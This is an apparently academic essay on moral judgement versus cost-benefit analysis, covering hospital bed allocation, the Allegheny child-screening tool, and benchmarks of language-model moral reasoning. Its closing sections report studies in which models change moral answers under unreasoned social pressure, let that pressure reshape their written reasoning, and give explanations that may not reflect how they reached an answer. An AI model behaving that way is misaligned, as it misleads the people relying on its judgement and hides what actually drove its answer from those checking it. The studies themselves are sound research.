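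There are simpler explanations of why some options are hard to compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes the view that "at least as good as" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so in borderline cases it is indeterminate which option is better. Others think one option is better but we can't tell which. On either view, a defender of cost-benefit analysis could say that a hospital still has to choose, and that comparing totals is a consistent way to do so.

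Parity also seems to permit a series of bad swaps. A musician might exchange her career for a legal one on a par with it, then exchange that for a musical career on a par with the legal one but slightly worse than her first. Chang replies that commitment gives the musician a reason to stay where she is. But she also says a person can undo a commitment a moment later, so commitment offers little protection against such swaps.

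Career-choice examples have a further limit because the person choosing is the one who lives with the result. A doctor who commits to helping the neediest shapes the lives of patients A and B. The doctor on the next shift might commit to saving the most years of life, and then a patient's survival would depend on who was on duty. Hospitals would have to make the commitment a public policy. They could also draw lots. In Chang's scheme, coin flips are only for equal options, but a lottery gives each patient the same chance, which is a reason to use one even if their claims aren't equal.

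A ranked list hides all of this. In the Cherwell interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang called forcing a ranking on such options "a kind of value distortion" and said AI models should learn to recognise hard choices and present them to people. Her research team is building tools for this, according to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*. One obstacle, which Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023) raise for robots, is that parity is not transitive. The pie with cream may be on a par with the sorbet, and the sorbet with the plain pie, yet the pie with cream is better than the plain pie. A single list from best to worst cannot show all three relations, even with ties.

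### The tragic question

Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguishes two questions that people may face when they choose. The obvious question is what to do. The tragic question is whether any of the options is free from serious moral wrongdoing. Cost-benefit analysis helps with the obvious question, but Nussbaum argues that people cannot use it to ask or answer the tragic one, and that it often hides the tragic question by making the obvious one seem like the only one to ask.

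A choice between two patients for one empty bed may not raise the tragic question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* points out that when a rescuer can save only one of two drowning people, few would say she is bound to do wrong. But suppose patient A is already in the bed, the hospital has promised A's family not to move A, and patient B is critically ill because the hospital gave B the wrong drug. Moving A would then break the hospital's promise, while leaving A in the bed would fail someone the hospital has already harmed. A sum of costs and benefits can favour one of these options by a wide margin without showing that either involves a wrong.

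Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for the wrong, loss or duty of repair that persists even after someone makes the best available choice. Bernard Williams made the idea prominent in 1965, with an argument that fits Sartre's student well. The student will rightly feel guilty about leaving his mother if he joins the Free French, or about avoiding the fight if he stays. Guilt is appropriate only for someone who has done wrong, so he does wrong either way.

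Lisa Tessman has since distinguished negotiable from non-negotiable moral requirements. Another good can make up for breaking a negotiable requirement, but breaking a non-negotiable one imposes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit can make up for. She argues that moral failure is unavoidable when two non-negotiable requirements conflict.

Critics object that regret would explain the student's feelings just as well as guilt. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will feel terrible about the pain, but she has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the student should feel guilt, and not just regret, assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. Guilt may not even require wrongdoing. A careful driver who kills a child on a sledge, whom he could not have seen in time, will probably feel guilty, and we would find it strange if he calmly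 said he had nothing to feel guilty about.

These objections seriously weaken the claim that the best choice can also be wrong, but they do less to weaken the case for a duty of repair. Ross thought that someone who breaks a small promise in order to help a person in need acts rightly, but should still make it up to the person who was let down. The hospital that moves A, even for excellent reasons, would owe A's family an explanation and perhaps more. The total leaves out this obligation because it includes only the difference between B's gain and A's loss.

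A consequentialist can include the debt in another way. Hooker notes that most act-consequentialists think guilt is appropriate only when feeling it does the most good, and presumably they would say the same of apologies. On this view, the hospital should apologise to A's family if apologising has the best effects, as it often will. This is usually the right advice, but the family might be offended by the reason for it.

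Nussbaum also argues that asking the tragic question has a practical use, because it helps people think about how to arrange society so that such choices come up less often. Hospital staff who are troubled by turning away either of two patients may ask why they had only one bed, which they would not do if they asked only which patient to admit. An economist could fairly reply that a good analysis would include a second bed as an option, but someone first has to see the shortage as a problem. The philosopher John Danaher, by contrast, counts it in favour of machines that they could relieve us of some tragic choices.

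### Noticing what matters

Sartre's student saw his mother's loneliness and his country's plight as more important than eating French cheese or wearing a uniform, although his choice would affect all of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral reasoning treats this selection of what matters as part of the reasoning, and says that it takes trained capacities and a broad range of emotional responses. Some of this selection happens in the words we use, since describing an act as callous or brave already picks out something that matters about it.

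In the hospital, a system may have the patients' ages, diagnoses and test results but no record that the hospital's mistake made B ill, or that A told a nurse last week never to put A on a ventilator. Either fact could change the decision. A doctor who talks to the nurse might learn of A's refusal before anyone weighs the options.

Defenders of consequentialism can accept nearly all of this. John Stuart Mill thought that people should mostly rely on everyday moral principles learned from experience instead of calculating afresh each time. They then have to notice when a case is unusual enough that the principles mislead. So utilitarians also need moral perception, and once somebody has noticed a fact, an analyst can include it in the sum. A program that prompts staff to check for earlier refusals of treatment might catch more of them than a tired doctor does. Analysts can therefore still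 use sums, but the need for moral perception is a reason not to trust a sum until somebody has compared it with the case at hand.

The harder problem is that one fact can change how much another matters. A's earlier arrival counts in A's favour, but not if A's relatives bribed a porter to move A up the queue. A formula that gives early arrival a fixed weight gets the bribery case wrong, which is an arithmetical form of what Kagan calls the additive fallacy. A programmer can add a term for bribery, then another for the next exception. Moral particularists deny that this process would ever produce defensible moral principles. Most other philosophers think moral decisions require both principles and judgement about the particular case.

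### Constraints as negative weights

A consequentialist can answer that the sums so far have been too simple. Hansson writes that an analysis can include the requirements of rights and duties "by assigning negative weights to violations", which then count as costs.

The argument is that people who accept a constraint usually think it holds in some cases and gives way in others, so they treat it as having a certain strength. We can find a number that matches that strength and put it into the sum, and the option with the highest total will then be the one they judge to be right. On this view, breaking the constraint was always a disadvantage to be weighed against the benefits, and people making moral judgements do this weighing without writing down the figures.

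Mill and Henry Sidgwick offered a deeper reason for thinking so. Sidgwick held that we can rationally resolve a conflict between two principles only by appealing to a third that is more general and better supported than either. Conflicts between these more general principles would have to be resolved in the same way, so there must be one final principle, which both took to be utility.

To test the reply, suppose that removing a patient who is still benefiting counts as losing half a life. Giving A's ventilator to B would gain only 0.3 expected lives, so A would keep it. Now suppose the ventilator could be adapted to serve three patients, each with B's prospects. Reassigning it would gain 1.7 expected lives, which outweighs the loss, so A would be removed. Many people would make both judgements, and for them the constraint works just like a large loss in the sum.

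Some people wouldn't remove A however many patients it saved. A sum can't represent their view by giving the removal a finite negative value, because saving enough patients would always outweigh it. A value of minus infinity could never be outweighed, but if every option involved removing somebody, every total would then be minus infinity, and removing five patients would rank the same as removing one. Even a one-in-a-million chance of a wrongful removal would have an expected value of minus infinity, so the hospital could never do anything that carried the slightest risk of one.

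A program can avoid this problem by first deleting any option that breaks the constraint, then adding up costs and benefits for the options that remain. Someone still has to decide how probable a violation must be before the program deletes an option, and what happens if it deletes them all. The procedure is easy to compute, but it doesn't weigh the constraint against costs and benefits, so it doesn't support the claim that all judgement comes down to weighing.

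Constraints that depend on who acts cause a different difficulty. Suppose that unless the doctor removes A, two doctors elsewhere will each wrongly remove a patient, and that all other effects are equal. If every removal counts as equally bad, two are worse than one, so the total favours removing A. Someone who accepts the constraint will still refuse, because they take it to mean "don't do this to A" rather than "keep the number of removals as low as possible".

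The sum can give the right answer only if each doctor's total counts a removal as worse when that doctor does it. The three doctors could then agree on every fact and still get different totals. This is mathematically possible, and philosophers who rewrite constraints in this way call it consequentialising. But it gives up one of the main attractions of cost-benefit analysis, a total that is the same for everyone. The hospital would also have to tell its system whose total to calculate. If all three doctors work for the same hospital and the hospital counts as the one who acts, all three removals are its own, and the total again favours removing A.

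The weights in a sum can themselves record moral judgements. The figure of half a life, for example, is the kind of number we would get by asking people how many patients it would take before they moved A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry makes a similar point about Ross's example. Saying that the duty to prevent an accident is "stronger" than the promise only restates the conclusion that we ought to prevent the accident.

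That may be slightly too dismissive. Once people have agreed on a weight, they can use it to notice that they are treating like cases differently, and they may change their minds. But Sidgwick was wrong to think that this requires a final principle. Rawls described people adjusting their principles to fit their firmest judgements, and their judgements to fit their principles, until the whole set is coherent. This is a rational way to deal with conflicts, and it doesn't need a common scale.

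### How far the contrast holds

Cost-benefit analysis in its usual form leaves out things that moral judgement considers, such as who does what to whom. By that analysis, B would get the intensive care bed whether it was empty or A was already in it.

The contrast between moral judgement and cost-benefit reasoning is much weaker if "cost-benefit reasoning" includes every possible scoring system. A program that removed forbidden options and then gave weight to rights, exceptions and who acts could probably reproduce any consistent judge's verdicts on cases the judge had already considered. But it would need those verdicts first, and a new case might depend on something nobody had thought to include.

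According to Wolff, the pure cost-benefit method is open to inspection but sometimes gives horrendous answers. Adjusting the weights improves the answers but leaves the analyst with little to say to anyone who disputes the adjustments. Even ordinary weights can be hard to defend. Detailed studies have put the annual cost of one problem gambler at between £373 and £35,300, and Wolff suspects that people mostly use such figures to support policies they already favoured.

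Unaided judgement has the same weakness in a worse form. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, complained that without an external standard people approve of whatever they are inclined to. Wolff adds that this leaves room for prejudice and corruption that nobody can detect. The doctor who overrules the total because A is already in the bed should therefore be ready to give that reason, and to say whether A would also keep the ventilator if three patients needed it.

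## Whether facts can be left to the system and values to a person

A doctor who keeps A in the bed should be able to explain why, but needn't work out anyone's chance of survival by hand. This suggests that the system could supply the facts and the doctor the values. The hospital could then use the best forecasts available without using a machine to set the value of a year of life.

### Two versions of the proposal

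Moor reached his version by treating computers as instruments. He argued that people should let a computer decide whenever that serves their goals better, which they can learn only by testing how competent it is and what happens when it decides. He rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions people want to make, because a computer that diagnosed illness far better than doctors could save many lives. He also rejected the rule that computers should never make decisions people make better, because some work is so dull or dangerous that sparing people from it is worth some loss of competence.

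People need a standard for judging the results of all this testing, which is why Moor wanted only people to set their basic goals and values and the priorities among them. His examples were promoting human life and happiness, reducing suffering and searching for truth. He argued that basic goals, by definition, can't be evaluated against any further goals. Since people want computers to work for human ends, he thought they should forbid computers to change those ends, for instance by sacrificing human welfare to promote computer welfare. He thought the ban would have little downside, because people rarely change their basic goals.

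In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) divide a decision into prediction and judgement. Prediction uses known information to generate new information, such as the chance that a card payment is fraudulent. Judgement, which they define much more narrowly than philosophers do, means working out the payoff of each action in each situation. A bank that knows whether a payment is fraudulent will approve or refuse it accordingly, but a bank that isn't sure also needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with letting a fraud through.

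The decision-maker picks the action x with the highest expected value of u(x, θ), where θ is the unknown state of the world. Prediction supplies the probabilities of the different θs, and judgement supplies u. Standard decision theory takes u as given, but Agrawal and colleagues assume that someone has to spend time and effort discovering it. In their example, a system gives a mass in a patient's liver a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. To decide whether to do a biopsy, someone must also judge what a biopsy, or doing nothing, would be worth in each of the three cases.

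In their model, even a perfect forecast is useless to someone who has no idea what the outcomes are worth, because that person would choose the same safe action whatever the forecast. Better prediction therefore tends to make judgement more valuable, as long as judgement isn't too difficult.

The model assumes that judgement has to come from people, but doesn't show it. Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote that they thought the assumption reasonable because AI systems at the time had no way to infer a person's payoffs outside simple experiments. People may also give up the part of the decision reserved for them. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, show that people will hand some decisions to machines even when human input would have improved them.

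### How sure is sure enough

Both versions require the system's share of the work to be free of values. The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued against this in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, long before such systems existed. Others had already argued that science involves values because scientists' values influence which problems they study. Rudner thought this argument was weak, because defenders of value-free science could reply that scientists choose a problem before the science begins.

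Rudner's own argument was about the science itself. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and can be less sure that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

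Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, explains that earlier philosophers tried to protect science by allowing values to affect how scientists discover ideas but not how they justify them. Rudner's argument is that values affect justification too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this argument to machine learning research. If researchers wrongly conclude that nobody can predict how people's lives will turn out, governments may miss a chance to make their policies more effective, while the opposite mistake may lead governments to waste public money on tools that don't work.

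The argument becomes exact when there are only two actions to choose from. Suppose a child-protection agency receives a call about a family and has to decide whether to investigate. Let p be the probability that the child will otherwise come to harm. F is the cost of a false alarm, which means investigating a family whose child was safe. M is the cost of a miss, which means leaving a child in danger. If correct decisions cost nothing, then:

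- investigating is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F;
- leaving the family alone is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × M.

Investigating is better when (1 − p) × F < p × M. Adding p × F to both sides gives F < p × (F + M), so the agency should act if

p > F/(F + M).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and if the two are equally bad, it is 0.5. Two agencies might therefore agree on every fact about a family, including that its risk is 0.3, and still act differently, because the agency with the first threshold would investigate and the agency with the second would not.

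The formula also works in reverse, so an agency that investigates whenever the probability is above t is acting as if a miss were (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. A programmer who sets the threshold at 0.2 because it seems cautious enough has decided, perhaps without realising it, that a missed case is four times as bad as a needless investigation. Any system that reports "high risk" instead of a probability must contain such a ratio.

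*AI Mismatches* (2025) notes that in child protection, false positives can separate families unjustly and false negatives can end in a child's death. The formula assumes that these harms can be added up and traded against each other. Someone who thinks a family has a right to be left alone unless there is real evidence against it would want a minimum value of p, however large M was.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

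Values enter a system in several places, including its threshold. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool illustrates some of the others. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used it since August 2016 to help call screeners decide which reports of suspected child neglect the county should investigate. State law already requires an investigation when a call alleges abuse.

The developers first had to choose what to predict. Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. But Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), two of whom helped to develop the tool, write in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that it predicts whether a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. A 2024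 brief by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services combines the two descriptions, referring to safety problems so serious that a judge will order a removal.

The developers couldn't train a model on harm that nobody had recorded, so they used removals from home as a substitute. This meant treating the past decisions of caseworkers and judges as a good enough guide to harm, even though a child may suffer for years without anyone noticing, and a judge may remove a child who would have been better off at home. *AI Mismatches* adds that the staff answering calls mostly want to know whether the child is safe now, which a two-year forecast doesn't tell them.

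The training data involved further choices. *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, describes about 800 variables per family, drawn from sources such as jail, juvenile-probation and public mental-health records. Families who pay for private treatment probably don't appear in the public mental-health records. The auditors also retrained the model without the juvenile-probation records. The chance that it would rank a child whom a court later removed from home above one who stayed hardly changed, falling from 0.739 to 0.737. But among families with a probation record, the share it labelled high risk fell by over 10%.

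The two models are almost equally accurate, so accuracy is a poor reason for choosing between them. Somebody has to decide whether a brother's old probation order should count against a family. The developers had set a threshold for including variables that they called "rather arbitrary" in a footnote to their 2017 report.

The tool then turns its probabilities into a ranking. Each child gets a score from 1 to 20, and each score covers 5% of the children in a set of older referrals. The screener sees only the highest score in the household. The ACLU imagines a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18, and a call about the five-year-old. The tool could reasonably show the screener a 5, an 18 or all three scores. Under the county's policy, the whole family counts as "high risk".

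Ranking families by their highest-scoring child makes sense if the main aim is to miss nobody, but it tends to move larger families up the list. The scale can also mislead, because courts remove fewer than half of the children who score 20, even though that score looks close to certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* makes the related point that search engines influence what people see by how they order results.

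The tool also makes some options easier to choose than others. If any child scores 18 or more and at least one is under 16, the screener sees a "high risk" notice without a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor approves a decision not to. A "low risk" notice recommends against investigating, but the screener can order an investigation without a supervisor's approval. Both notices are about whether to investigate, although according to the county's page, staff can also offer services, referrals or other less intrusive help.

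If a family's only child scores 18, that child's chance of removal is below 0.5, because even among children who score 20, fewer than half are later taken from home. By the threshold formula, investigating this family by default makes sense only if a miss is worse than a false alarm. Many people would agree that it is, but no forecast could establish that.

The county has also changed its rules for the "low risk" notice. At first a family qualified for the notice if it had a score below 11 and no child under 12. Later a score of 12 or less and no child under 7 was enough. Under the new rule, a family with a score of 9 whose youngest child is nine gets a recommendation against investigation that it wouldn't have got before, even if the forecast is the same.

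None of this shows that the tool makes decisions worse. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that calls about Black children had been 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than calls about White children, and that the tool reduced this gap by about 3 points. False positives and false negatives both fell for both groups. If both kinds of error become rarer, that is an improvement regardless of how much worse one is than the other. The result still depends on the choice of target, because the researchers defined errors by later removals.

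The ACLU found that the county's rules would label 33% of Black households high risk, against 20% of other households. This is compatible with the finding by Rittenhouse and colleagues, because the ACLU compared two groups under the tool, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared the tool with what screeners had done without it.

### Johnson's criticism of Moor

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025) disagrees with the conclusion of Moor's 1979 paper. She suggests that people cannot keep computers from choosing human values and goals, because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined with computer decision-making.

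The Allegheny tool largely supports her view. Keeping children safe and keeping families together are both basic values, and the threshold for an investigation sets a priority between them. If Moor's ban covers priorities like this one, it applies to every system that turns a probability into a label, which is much broader than he intended.

Moor could reply that people chose the target and the cut-offs, so the computer only applied their values. This reply works well for the cut-offs but less well for the variables. The developers used a procedure that selected variables that helped predict removals. It kept the juvenile-probation records, which helped very slightly, so nobody had to decide that a brother's probation should count against a child. Virginia's regulatory tool could cause the same problem if the missing figure it guessed was a value weight.

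Moor gives the example of a company announcing that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only worked out which 20% of employees have the least seniority. Moor used this to warn against exaggerating what computers can do, but the announcement also hides the managers' value choices to cut jobs and to use seniority as the test.

His conclusion therefore makes more sense as a duty for people than as a limit on computers. The duty is to find the value choices in a system and make them deliberately. Rudner wanted the same from scientists, who he thought would otherwise make such choices "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly". To Rudner, objectivity meant being precise about which value judgements an inquiry contains.

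### Bringing the values into the open

The most direct remedy is for the system to report a probability of 0.3 and leave the threshold to a person. Rudner argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, so the question of how much evidence is enough comes up again. This isn't very convincing, since people can be 30% confident of something without first accepting a further claim about their confidence. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but that scientists who advise policy-makers still have to make value judgements, for deep-seated practical reasons. Even a developer who reports only probabilities has to decide whether to give a single figure or a range, and how wide any range should be.

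Reporting probabilities is still a clear improvement on labels. The tool in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, displays a family's highest score beside a chart of how often children with each score enter foster care within two years. A screener who sees that chart is less likely to mistake a score of 20 for near certainty. But the chart shows removals rather than harm, and each screener still needs a threshold for investigating. Given a probability of 0.3, one screener might investigate because they think a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, while a colleague who thinks the two are equally bad closes the case. People may also ignore the numbers. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range.

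The agency could instead set one ratio for everyone and publish it. People could then argue about whether a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless investigation. The agency would have to publish the right numbers, because computer scientists also use "weights" for the numbers in a model that set how strongly each variable affects the prediction. Those weights don't reveal how the agency compares its two kinds of error. Some value choices, such as using removals to stand for harm, have no number to publish. People may also overlook what is published. The developers' "rather arbitrary" remark had been public for about six years when the ACLU's auditors raised it as a problem.

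A system can also show how its recommendations change under other weights. The doctor would then have seen that a slightly different discount rate gives the bed to the other patient. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for donated kidneys. Nearly 30% of the kidneys that American surgeons recover from deceased donors never reach a patient. Coordinators normally offer each kidney to patients in order of priority. They can go out of order to place one that might otherwise go to waste, but this is unfair to the patients they skip.

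Pollack and colleagues use the same threshold rule. They plot how many hard-to-place kidneys a model would catch, and how many easy ones it would needlessly send out of order, as the importance of saving a kidney relative to keeping to the list varies. They needed a single ratio for the rest of their analysis, and chose to count saving a kidney as twice as important. At that ratio, and leaving out the lowest-quality kidneys, their most accurate model caught 66.7% of the hard-to-place ones and needlessly sent 13.7% of the others out of order. The plot shows what each ratio would achieve, but neither the plot nor more data on kidneys can show which ratio is right.

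Varying the weights is most helpful when the decision stays the same. Suppose everyone in a debate thinks a miss is between one and nine times as bad as a false alarm. Their thresholds for investigating a family then lie between 0.1 and 0.5, so they would all investigate a family with an estimated risk of 0.7 and leave alone one with a risk of 0.05. The disagreement about values affects only the families with risks between 0.1 and 0.5, and the system could pass those cases to a person along with the reason.

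The kidney system already treats statistical uncertainty roughly this way. Each of its two simpler models recommends an action only if its whole 99% confidence interval falls on one side of the threshold. The system settles 93.5% of cases this way and defers the rest, including any where the two models conflict. The same method could work for disputed weights, but someone would have to decide which weights were reasonable enough to include.

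That someone could be an elected council or a professional body. The ACLU's main complaint about the Allegheny tool was that its design choices worked as policy without meaningful democratic oversight. The county did consult the community, and it published an independent ethical review, which found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier approaches. But how much that accuracy matters depends on whether the tool predicts the right thing. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) proposes a way to find out what people with a stake in such tools consider fair, and the answers could inform a council's vote.

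A ratio set by vote would have more authority than one guessed by a programmer, and it would be the same for every family. But the council couldn't debate 800 variables, so it would have to leave most of them to the developers. Its voters might also accept false alarms too readily if the investigations mostly affected other people.

Any single ratio also treats all false alarms as equally bad. But an investigation may do far more damage than usual when a mother has just left a violent partner and will stop asking for help if officials question her about her children. A screener who learns this from the call has a good reason to use a higher F than the one the council voted for.

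## Whether an AI system can make moral judgements

Given a transcript of the call, a language model could also pick out the caller's remark that she left her partner last week and write a sensible paragraph on why officials should hold off. If that counts as moral judgement, people could hand over more than forecasts to AI systems. Those who say it doesn't count usually argue that machines calculate and only people judge.

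### Weizenbaum and Moor on competence

Weizenbaum held a strong version of this view. Moor quotes him as allowing that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, much as they can flip coins. Weizenbaum accepted that some of these decisions might be correct, but held that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He compared computers to outsiders to a culture, whose grounds for deciding are bound to be inappropriate there.

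Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A visiting physician may know little about a community's customs and still make better medical decisions than anyone who lives there. Moor also found the word "bases" ambiguous. It could mean a computer's inner workings or the justifications it can give, and Weizenbaum hadn't shown that either must be unacceptable.

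The physician is a convenient example for Moor because the visitor and the community agree on what it means to get well. An outsider who has to settle a family's quarrel over an inheritance might know every fact and still not see which ones matter to the family. Moor could reply that the outsider only needs more information, but in 1979 nobody knew how to give a computer that kind of information. Language models have since learned from an enormous amount of text in which insiders argue about such quarrels.

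Moor himself thought that a computer's level of ability at an intellectual task is an empirical matter. What counts as evidence depends on the standards for the decision. Standards are clear when every decision is plainly correct or incorrect, as in betting on horses. Wins and losses show how good a bettor is, so justifications matter little. Standards are fuzzy when it's hard to say which decisions are correct, as in choosing a career or grading essays. Justifications matter more as standards get fuzzier. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are correct, for example, but a colleague can check the reasons for each one.

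Choosing which of two patients gets the only bed involves both kinds of standard. Over many cases, a hospital can check whether about 60% of the patients forecast to have a 60% chance of survival do survive. It has no such record of which patient should have had the bed. By Moor's test, a thousand accurate forecasts are therefore not yet evidence that a system is competent to choose between the patients.

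Moor thought a computer might conceivably justify its legal decisions with anything from detailed precedents to a superb theory of justice. He thought evidence about its internal workings would be useful but not essential, since we usually judge other people competent without such evidence.

### What language models change

The contrast between calculation and judgement fits cost-benefit analysis well, because the program adds up the effects of each option. A language model also does a lot of arithmetic. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, picks a piece, and repeats. But these probabilities are about which words come next rather than whether patients survive, and nobody has entered a weight for the value of a year of life.

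If a doctor describes the two patients to such a model, its answer may cover A's earlier arrival, the promise to A's family and the hospital's mistake with B's drug without adding anything up. "Machines calculate" is then true of how the model runs but a poor description of the reasoning in its answer.

This weakens Weizenbaum's contrast, but it also removes an advantage of a formula. A doctor who disputes a cost-benefit analysis can find the discount rate and change it. A language model's answers also favour some considerations over others, but researchers can't look up its priorities as a single number and have to infer them from its answers in many cases.

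A language model's justifications are also less informative than MYCIN's, which reported the rules that had produced its advice. The model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, and Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, points out that the explanation may not reflect how the model reached that answer. To apply Moor's test, we need to read the justifications and also check whether the decisions change when a relevant fact changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does.

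### How good the reasons are

MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, tests the justifications that models give for moral judgements. It contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. For each one, professional philosophers wrote a weighted checklist of points that a good analysis should cover. Models write an analysis, and another language model marks it against the checklist. Strong models scored only about 60% to 75%.

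Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this understated what the models could do, because a good answer need not mention every relevant point. They asked models to write a checklist for each of 100 of the dilemmas, as the philosophers had done, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models covered.

| Model | Philosophers' points covered by its checklist | Score for its written analysis |
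|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The last four models are small, and their checklists are about as good as those of the large ones. A list of general questions, such as whether the answer considers everyone affected, will probably match much of what any philosopher writes, so the comparison probably doesn't show that Mistral 7B is better at moral reasoning than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result is good evidence that models know what kinds of things matter morally, but weaker evidence that they can tell which of them should decide a particular case.

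Zhu and Lazar also found fault with the philosophers. The benchmark's instructions asked for points that most good answers would include, but 44% of the 11,450 points were too specific. After GPT-5.4 rewrote these and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the original points were probably unfair, but more general points are also easier to satisfy. With the rewritten points, Gemma 3 4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0% and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%, a difference too small to help a hospital decide which one to trust.

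The models' checklists contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers'. Most of the extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as advice to connect the reasoning to the conclusion. The models and philosophers had about the same number of unique points on consequences, but the models had more on duties, rights and autonomy (397 to 237).

No philosopher took the original test, so nobody knows what a good human analysis would score. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge this, and add that the method can't establish whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasons. They describe earlier work by Kilov and colleagues in which models' moral reasoning was rated at a human level or better under favourable conditions. A tidy written dilemma is one such condition, because its writer has already picked out most of what matters.

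Other researchers want different tests. *Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating moral reasoning, argues that most benchmarks check whether models reproduce the spread of human values, and few check whether they apply moral principles correctly. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) comes closer to Moor's idea. It takes a model's verdict on each of 200 ambiguous dilemmas, asks critical questions about the argument, and scores the defence instead of the verdict. The risk is that a fluent model could defend either side equally well.

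### Irrelevant details and social pressure

A moral judgement that depends on irrelevant details is flawed, however good the written reasons for it are. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 short stories and pictures with no bearing on the moral question, such as a story about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. They placed these before moral scenarios and measured how the probability of each answer changed. They tested the stories on GPT-4.1 and three small models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B).

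In scenarios where the right action was obvious, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run, an unpleasant story lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose it by about 30 percentage points on average. However, no model did more than about 9 points worse after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one, so most of Llama's drop came from adding any story at all rather than from the unpleasant smell in the story. In ambiguous scenarios, the stories shifted the models' answers by 10 to 21 points.

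Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made some of them worse. GPT-4.1 shifted less than the small models throughout, so stronger models may be less affected.

People have similar weaknesses. Shaw and colleagues cite older experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and lawnmower noise made them less helpful, though critics have questioned experiments of this kind. People did not take the models' test in the new study, so we can't say whether people or models have steadier judgement.

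A second kind of irrelevant influence is pressure from other people. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) asked nine models factual and moral questions with two possible answers. They then told the models that experts or most people favoured one answer, without giving a reason. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, four Llama 3 models, Mistral 24B and two Qwen3 models.

On factual questions, the models corrected 40% of their wrong answers when pressured toward the right answer, and changed 32% of their right answers when pressured toward a wrong one. On moral questions, both rates were about 37%, so pressure was about as likely to spoil a right answer as to correct a wrong one. Asking the models to reason step by step raised both rates to about 51%, while telling them to judge independently cut both to about 17%.

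These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because before any pressure the models had matched the benchmark's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, which is about chance. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, pressure towards the benchmark will work as well as pressure away from it. The study therefore shows how easily some models change their answers, but not that models with sound moral views give them up. GPT-4o mini changed its moral answers more than 60% of the time in either direction, while GPT-4o did so about 14% of the time. This study had no human comparison either, and a person with no firm view might also reasonably listen to experts.

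Kim and Flanigan also examined 500 pieces of written reasoning from cases where a model had given in to misleading pressure. In about 35% of the factual cases, the reasoning reached the right conclusion but the model still gave the wrong answer. This happened in only 16% of the moral cases. In most of the other moral cases, the reasoning itself had incorporated the suggestion. If a senior consultant tells the hospital's system that all the doctors favour B, the system may give a plausible argument for B, and nobody reading it would notice that the consultant's remark had changed its answer.

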